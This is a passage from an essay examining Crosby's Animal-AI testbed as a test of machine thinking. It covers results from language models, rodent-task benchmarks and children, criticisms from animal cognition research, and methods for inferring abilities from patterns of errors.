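Crosby was not arguing against language models in particular. They are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and are then trained further with rewards for good answers, so nobody writes out their rules of reasoning. Crosby also wanted machines to learn by prediction, but from sights and movements rather than words. His criticism of hand-written symbolic systems is still reasonable, but his broader complaint that AI was wrong to start from language has held up much less well.

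The proof also poses a problem for the idea that thinking can develop only in something that acts on its surroundings. Anyone who holds this idea must either deny that Claude thinks when it works on a proof or count writing a program and reading its output as acting on surroundings. Denying it will seem strained to those who, in Danón's account, reserve the word "thinking" for activities such as reasoning and conjecturing, since mathematics consists almost entirely of these. Counting programs as surroundings preserves the idea, but then it is no longer clear why a machine should need an arena with gravity and food.

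None of this affects Crosby's account of how animals came to think, or shows that a machine that can prove theorems can also work out where a ball went after it rolled behind a wall. He had complained that conversation doesn't test this kind of thinking. The obvious way to test it in a language model is to put the model in the arena.

### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* describes the first such attempt, in 2024. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which can all take in pictures as well as text. Each model made three attempts at 40 of the 900 tests, four from each of the ten competition levels. A written prompt described the goal, the objects and the dangers, and gave tips on distances and angles. The model then received a picture and replied with a short script that could use three commands: Go, to roll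 a given distance; Turn, to rotate by a given angle; and Think, to reason in words before moving. After the script ran, the model received a new picture and could write another script.

All three models passed some tests on the two easiest levels, which involve fetching food and choosing between foods, but passed only occasionally on later levels. None of them beat the top ten entrants from 2019 at any level, and children aged six to ten did better than the models throughout. The harder levels allowed little comparison because the models passed almost no tests and the competition agents often did poorly too.

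The researchers then added a worked example with pictures to the prompt, similar to the short video the children had watched before playing. They tried this only on the first three levels, and it made no notable difference overall. With the example, GPT-4o did better on two of those levels and Gemini did worse on two. Each model had 12 trials per level, so a few lucky runs could account for these changes.

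Some of the failures probably came from the controls. The model received no observations while a script was running, so if it turned the agent right round, it could miss food lying off to one side. In many trials it aimed the agent almost correctly, but the agent rolled just past the food and had to turn back. The model could write at most 30 scripts per test, which was a particular problem when there was a lot of food to collect or the path needed small corrections. The children and the 2019 agents could adjust their course at every step. The children could also learn from one test to the next, whereas each model started every test afresh. A model that locates the food but can't steer to it gets the same score as one that never locates it, so the results are weak evidence about what the models understood.

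These models are also two years old, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within six months of the benchmark's launch. There don't seem to be any published results for 2025 or 2026 language models on the Animal-AI testbed, so it isn't known how current models would do.

The closest newer test is *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026), which turned nine rodent experiments, including an eight-armed maze and a chamber with levers, into small worlds drawn in text characters. The models got the same general instructions for every task and had to discover the goal from the rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time on average, compared with 38.0% for random moves and a rough figure of 78.9% for rodents. In the eight-armed maze, where the animal has to remember which arms it has already visited, Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, while the best of the smaller, freely downloadable models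 succeeded 10% of the time.

The comparison with rodents is rough. Bugaud estimated the rodent figure from published learning curves, and took each model's best result from three ways of drawing each world. Using only the overhead map would lower the models' scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 around the rodent level. In the water maze, a rodent has to find a platform hidden below the surface, but the text version marks the platform with a symbol. The models' training data may well have included descriptions of these famous experiments.

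The shuttle box reversed the usual ranking. In this task, a signal comes before an unpleasant event, and the animal has to learn to cross to the other side of the box in time. Most of the leading models did so in only 10% to 40% of trials, while a simple reinforcement-learning program that scored zero on the spatial mazes did so every time. Learning to respond to a warning is among the most basic kinds of animal learning, so Moravec's paradox may apply even to tasks that require no vision and very little movement.

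The text worlds don't require judging distance from a picture or steering a rolling ball, which gave the 2024 models so much trouble. Bugaud also tested newer, more capable models, and nobody can tell from these two studies how much each difference matters. Someone could find out by running a current model in Crosby's arena, with control over every step, and then giving it the same tests as text maps. If it passed on the maps but failed in the arena, perception and control would be the likely problem. If it failed on both, Crosby would have a much better case that language models lack some of the thinking his tests were meant to detect.

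## What passing or failing the tests shows

Crosby calls his testbed a fallible marker of thinking, but he also says a perfect score would settle whether an agent can think. To support the stronger claim, he lists ten things an agent that passed every test could do. For example, it could find efficient paths, keep a useful model of its surroundings in the dark, and choose the right tool when only one would work. He thinks it would be hard to deny that such an agent could think.

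Some items on this list describe behaviour, such as getting round a wall, while others describe what happens inside the agent, such as keeping a model. The tests record only behaviour, so Crosby also has to assume that nothing could pass the whole set without the inner abilities. He doesn't defend this assumption at length, but relies on the tests being secret and varied, which should make it hard to pass them all in any other way.

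Secrecy matters because, as Crosby grants, it would be fairly easy to train an agent on a task such as Köhler's box and banana if its makers knew about it beforehand. Two agents could therefore make exactly the same moves, and Crosby would give credit only to the one that hadn't trained on the task. Teachers do the same when a student has seen the exam paper. Practice on a task makes an unthinking agent more likely to pass it, so by Bayes' rule the pass is weaker evidence of thinking. The trained agent may still be able to think, as a person who learned the box trick from a friend can, but passing no longer proves it. Interpreting a score therefore requires knowing how the agent learned.

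Using varied tests strengthens the evidence of thinking only if different tests need different shortcuts. Suppose an unthinking agent has a 40% chance of passing each of ten tests. If the passes are independent, the agent's chance of passing all ten is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But if a single shortcut works on all ten, that chance could be as high as 40%. Crosby's own reactive program passed about a third of the testbed's 900 tests with a few rules about colours, so the tests provide far fewer than 900 independent pieces of evidence.

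### Why success is hard to interpret

Nobody seems to have published a sustained reply to Crosby's article. The most relevant criticism is of animal research in general, and Crosby mentions much of it himself.

Critics have long complained that associative learning can explain many apparently clever performances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cat that is shut in a puzzle box, opens it by accident and gradually repeats whatever worked. In 2018 Johan Lind extended this explanation to behaviour that looks like planning. Crosby cites Lind and notes that associative learning is similar to the reinforcement learning that many AI programs use.

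In the Aesop's fable task, a bird that knocks in one stone by accident may simply learn that stones bring the food closer. Adding a beaker of sand doesn't rule this out if the bird gets several attempts, because it can also learn that stones dropped on sand never bring the food closer.

This is why Crosby cares about what the bird does the first time. But a bird choosing at random between two beakers will be right half the time, and each bird gets only one first try. If four birds chose at random, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four picked the water. A bird could also choose correctly the first time because it had already learned something useful from dropping things into puddles.

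Computer simulations have shown that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina describe a simulation of scrub jays in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*. These birds often move their hidden food if another bird watched them hide it. They may understand that the other bird knows where the food is, or they may have learned that food tends to disappear after another bird has been around. In 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues added a third possibility, that being watched is stressful and that stress makes jays hide food more often. Their simulated bird behaved like the real ones without any understanding of other minds. In 2023 Johanni Brea and colleagues built two models of how such birds remember their hiding places. Both matched the birds' behaviour in the laboratory, although only one replayed past experiences.

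The associative explanation may still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a complaint that researchers can make up an associative account of any result after seeing it, and many philosophers deny that such accounts deserve preference just because they seem simpler. An animal may also use both kinds of process, for instance by learning a causal fact through association and then reasoning with it.

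Other critics doubt the evidence from animal cognition research. Benjamin Farrar and Ljerka Ostojić argued in 2019 that the field tests too few animals and favours studies that find exceptional abilities. In a later survey of 210 researchers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, the median researcher expected to publish 80% of their studies. Of those who explained why some went unpublished, 29 mentioned negative or uninteresting results.

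Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that species evolve particular skills for particular circumstances, so an animal can be excellent at one kind of task and poor at another. For example, domesticated animals can follow a human's pointing finger to hidden food, while apes generally can't unless they have had a lot of experience with people. If Bräuer and colleagues are right, there is no single animal level of intelligence for a machine to reach, and no known animal corresponds to a high total score. Crosby's argument doesn't depend on there being such a level, since he asks a single agent to pass all the tests.

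Crosby's answer to the problems of animal research is that programs are much easier to test. If researchers report an agent's results on the whole set of tests, one lucky success won't attract much attention. This answers the worry about sampling well, but it doesn't help much with inferring mechanism from behaviour. Running an Aesop's fable task a thousand times would show how often an agent chooses the water, but it might not show why.

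### How children did

Crosby reported that he could pass all the tests himself, but he had helped to design them. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 agents from the 2019 competition on 40 of the tests, four from each level. The children watched a two-minute video, practised in tutorial rounds and then played at home in a web browser, steering with the arrow keys. The researchers left out any children or agents that did badly on the four tests from the easiest level.

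On average, the children earned 0.61 of the available points and the agents earned 0.34. The two groups did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels. The children did significantly better on the other eight, although both groups were poor at using tools. The two best agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, scored at about the 22nd percentile of the children's scores.

The children found the tests hard, though. Their average score was below the average pass mark, even though they had twice as long as the agents. They were given the extra time because five adults in a pilot study had failed several tests within the original limit. At least six children solved each test, so none of the 40 tests was beyond children of this age, but passing all of them is much harder for one child.

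This weakens Crosby's claim that his tests are easy for known thinkers. He objected that the imitation game's standard would exclude about half of all people, but requiring an agent to pass every one of his tests would probably exclude most of these children, who can obviously think. He could lower the pass mark, but then shortcuts would be more of a problem. It would be more sensible to keep the high mark and draw conclusions only from a pass, though that gives up much of the advantage he claimed over Turing.

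Some of the difficulty had little to do with thinking. Scores didn't clearly rise with age, and experience of video games seemed to explain them better. Two of the tests were based on string-pulling, in which an animal pulls a string or hook to bring food within reach. Human infants can do this in a laboratory at about 42 weeks old, but the children tested, who were older, did poorly on the simulated versions. The agent can't pull, so a child had to turn away from the food and push a handle, or reverse into it. The hook was also too large to see all at once.

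These results cast doubt on the tests' construct validity, or how well they measure the abilities they are meant to measure. If a ten-year-old can fail a string-pulling test because of the controls and the camera, a program can fail it for the same reasons.

The agents' results raise the same doubt about passes. Ironbar passed one test of delayed gratification that Trrrrr failed, but the results were reversed on another test, in which the lights also went out. If both tests measured a general ability to wait for a better reward, an agent with that ability should have passed both, unless the darkness was the problem. Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues suspect that neither agent had the ability and that each succeeded because of some detail of the layout.

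The children played without supervision, so some may have had help from their parents, and each child received only one score per test. The comparison is good evidence that children beat the 2019 agents, but weaker evidence about any particular ability.

### What the tests leave out

Crosby admits that his tests leave out some important abilities. An agent never has to learn about a new object during a test, because its makers know all the objects in advance. The agent has just a ball for a body, and it never has to cooperate, compete or work out what another creature knows.

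Crosby replies that the tests are already very hard and that researchers have to set a limit somewhere. Familiar objects can still behave in new ways when combined, as when six walls form a ramp that food rolls down. If an agent comes close to passing every test, he expects it will be easier to judge whether anything essential is missing.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that passing would be enough. A test of thinking doesn't have to cover everything a thinker can do, and a hermit who never deals with other people can still think. Leaving out new objects even has an advantage, because an agent that could learn about them by trial and error might solve a test the same way as the bird with the stones. But learning what an unfamiliar thing does is a large part of what makes animals seem intelligent. An agent that could never do this, even if it passed all 900 tests, would be a strange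 example of a thinking machine.

Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz (2024), in *Articulated Animal AI*, have since given the agent four two-part legs, with eight joints it has to control to walk. They kept modified versions of the competition's ten levels and added an introductory level, where the agent learns to reach food, and a "body awareness" level, where it crosses rough ground. They haven't reported any agents' scores, so their version doesn't yet show whether a body with limbs makes the tests more informative. Crossing rough ground may also measure balance more than awareness.

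Their software generates layouts at random, so an agent can't memorise a fixed set. They have also reserved some layouts for future testing. However, the same generator produces the training and test layouts, and Crosby wanted tests that differ from the training in less predictable ways. An agent could become good at everything this generator produces and still fail a new test designed by a person.

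### Learning from errors

One proposed repair is to pay more attention to how an agent fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes signature testing, a 2022 proposal by Alex Taylor and colleagues to look for the errors, limits and biases that a particular way of thinking would produce. An explanation then has to fit the mistakes as well as the successes. Suppose a crow chooses water over sand and stones over corks, but doesn't realise that the water will rise faster in a narrow tube than in a wide one. It would be wrong to say simply that the crow understands water or that it doesn't.

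The same approach has worked with people. In 2013 Peter Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people predict whether a tower of blocks will fall by running something like a rough physics simulation in their heads. Their computer model matched people's illusions and biases as well as their correct predictions, which makes it a more convincing explanation than a model that only got the answers right. Halina (2024), in *Animal Minds*, supports signature testing but wants researchers to use neuroscience and biology more, because several explanations often fit the same behaviour.

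Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, try to separate an agent's abilities by comparing its results on many tests. In one of their examples, food disappears behind one of three walls. To get it, an agent has to treat the hidden food as still there, remember which wall it is behind and find a way to it over ramps. If the agent fails, any of the three could be the problem. In simplified form, the method treats them as separate steps that must all succeed:

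chance of passing = P(treats food as still there) × P(remembers the place) × P(reaches it)

Suppose an agent remembers places 90% of the time and reaches visible food 90% of the time in other tests. With perfect object permanence, it should pass about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the object permanence tests. If it passes only 20%, the remaining factor is about 0.20 ÷ 0.81, or 0.25, so object permanence is probably the weak point. Better navigation wouldn't help much, because even an agent that always reached its target would pass only about 0.25 × 0.9 = 22%.

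The full method starts with a wide range of possible ability levels and narrows it by comparing the agent's passes and failures with what each test demanded, such as how far away the food was and how long it was out of sight. Burden and colleagues applied a simple version to 68 entrants in the 2019 competition, using 69 easy tests. Two entrants, Thursday and MadStorks, passed 30% and 28% of the tests. The method suggested that Thursday was better at navigating than MadStorks but tended to go right even when the food was on the left. The estimates for both entrants are quite uncertain, but a total score could not have suggested this difference.

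To check the method, half of the team invented 30 imaginary agents and generated test results for them. The other half had to work out what each agent was like from the results alone. They described about 75% of the agents correctly and were especially good at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent.

The method wrongly gave top marks for object permanence to two agents that just went to wherever they had last seen the food. These agents passed 99% and 94% of the tests, so both would have cleared Crosby's suggested cut-off of 90%. Going back to where food disappeared is a simple kind of object permanence by a purely behavioural definition, but the rule fails when food moves while it is out of sight.

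Only 36 of the 2,188 tests, taken from an experiment with newly hatched chicks, exposed this weakness. The agent sees food rolling away, the lights go out, and the food turns off its path and ends up behind a barrier. When the lights come back on, there is only one place the food could be. An agent that heads for where it last saw the food falls into a danger zone. Failing so few tests hardly affected the total. Burden and colleagues concluded that such tests should count for more when an agent has passed almost everything else.

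The method covers only the explanations that its users put into it. One imaginary agent had object permanence in tests with cups but mostly not in other tests. The model could not represent that difference, so the analysis indicated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. Crosby's argument has a similar weakness. Passing many tests can rule out the shortcuts that someone thought to test for, but the agent may be using another one.

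Recent work on language models shows why their errors are worth studying. In 2025, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz urged AI researchers to adopt the methods of comparative cognition, and the 2026 rodent tests in CheeseBench are a good place to do so. Most of the leading models did badly in the shuttle box, where they had to respond to a warning signal. A researcher could vary the signal, the delay and the wording of the instructions to find out whether the models were slow to learn what the signal meant, or had learned it but didn't act on it.
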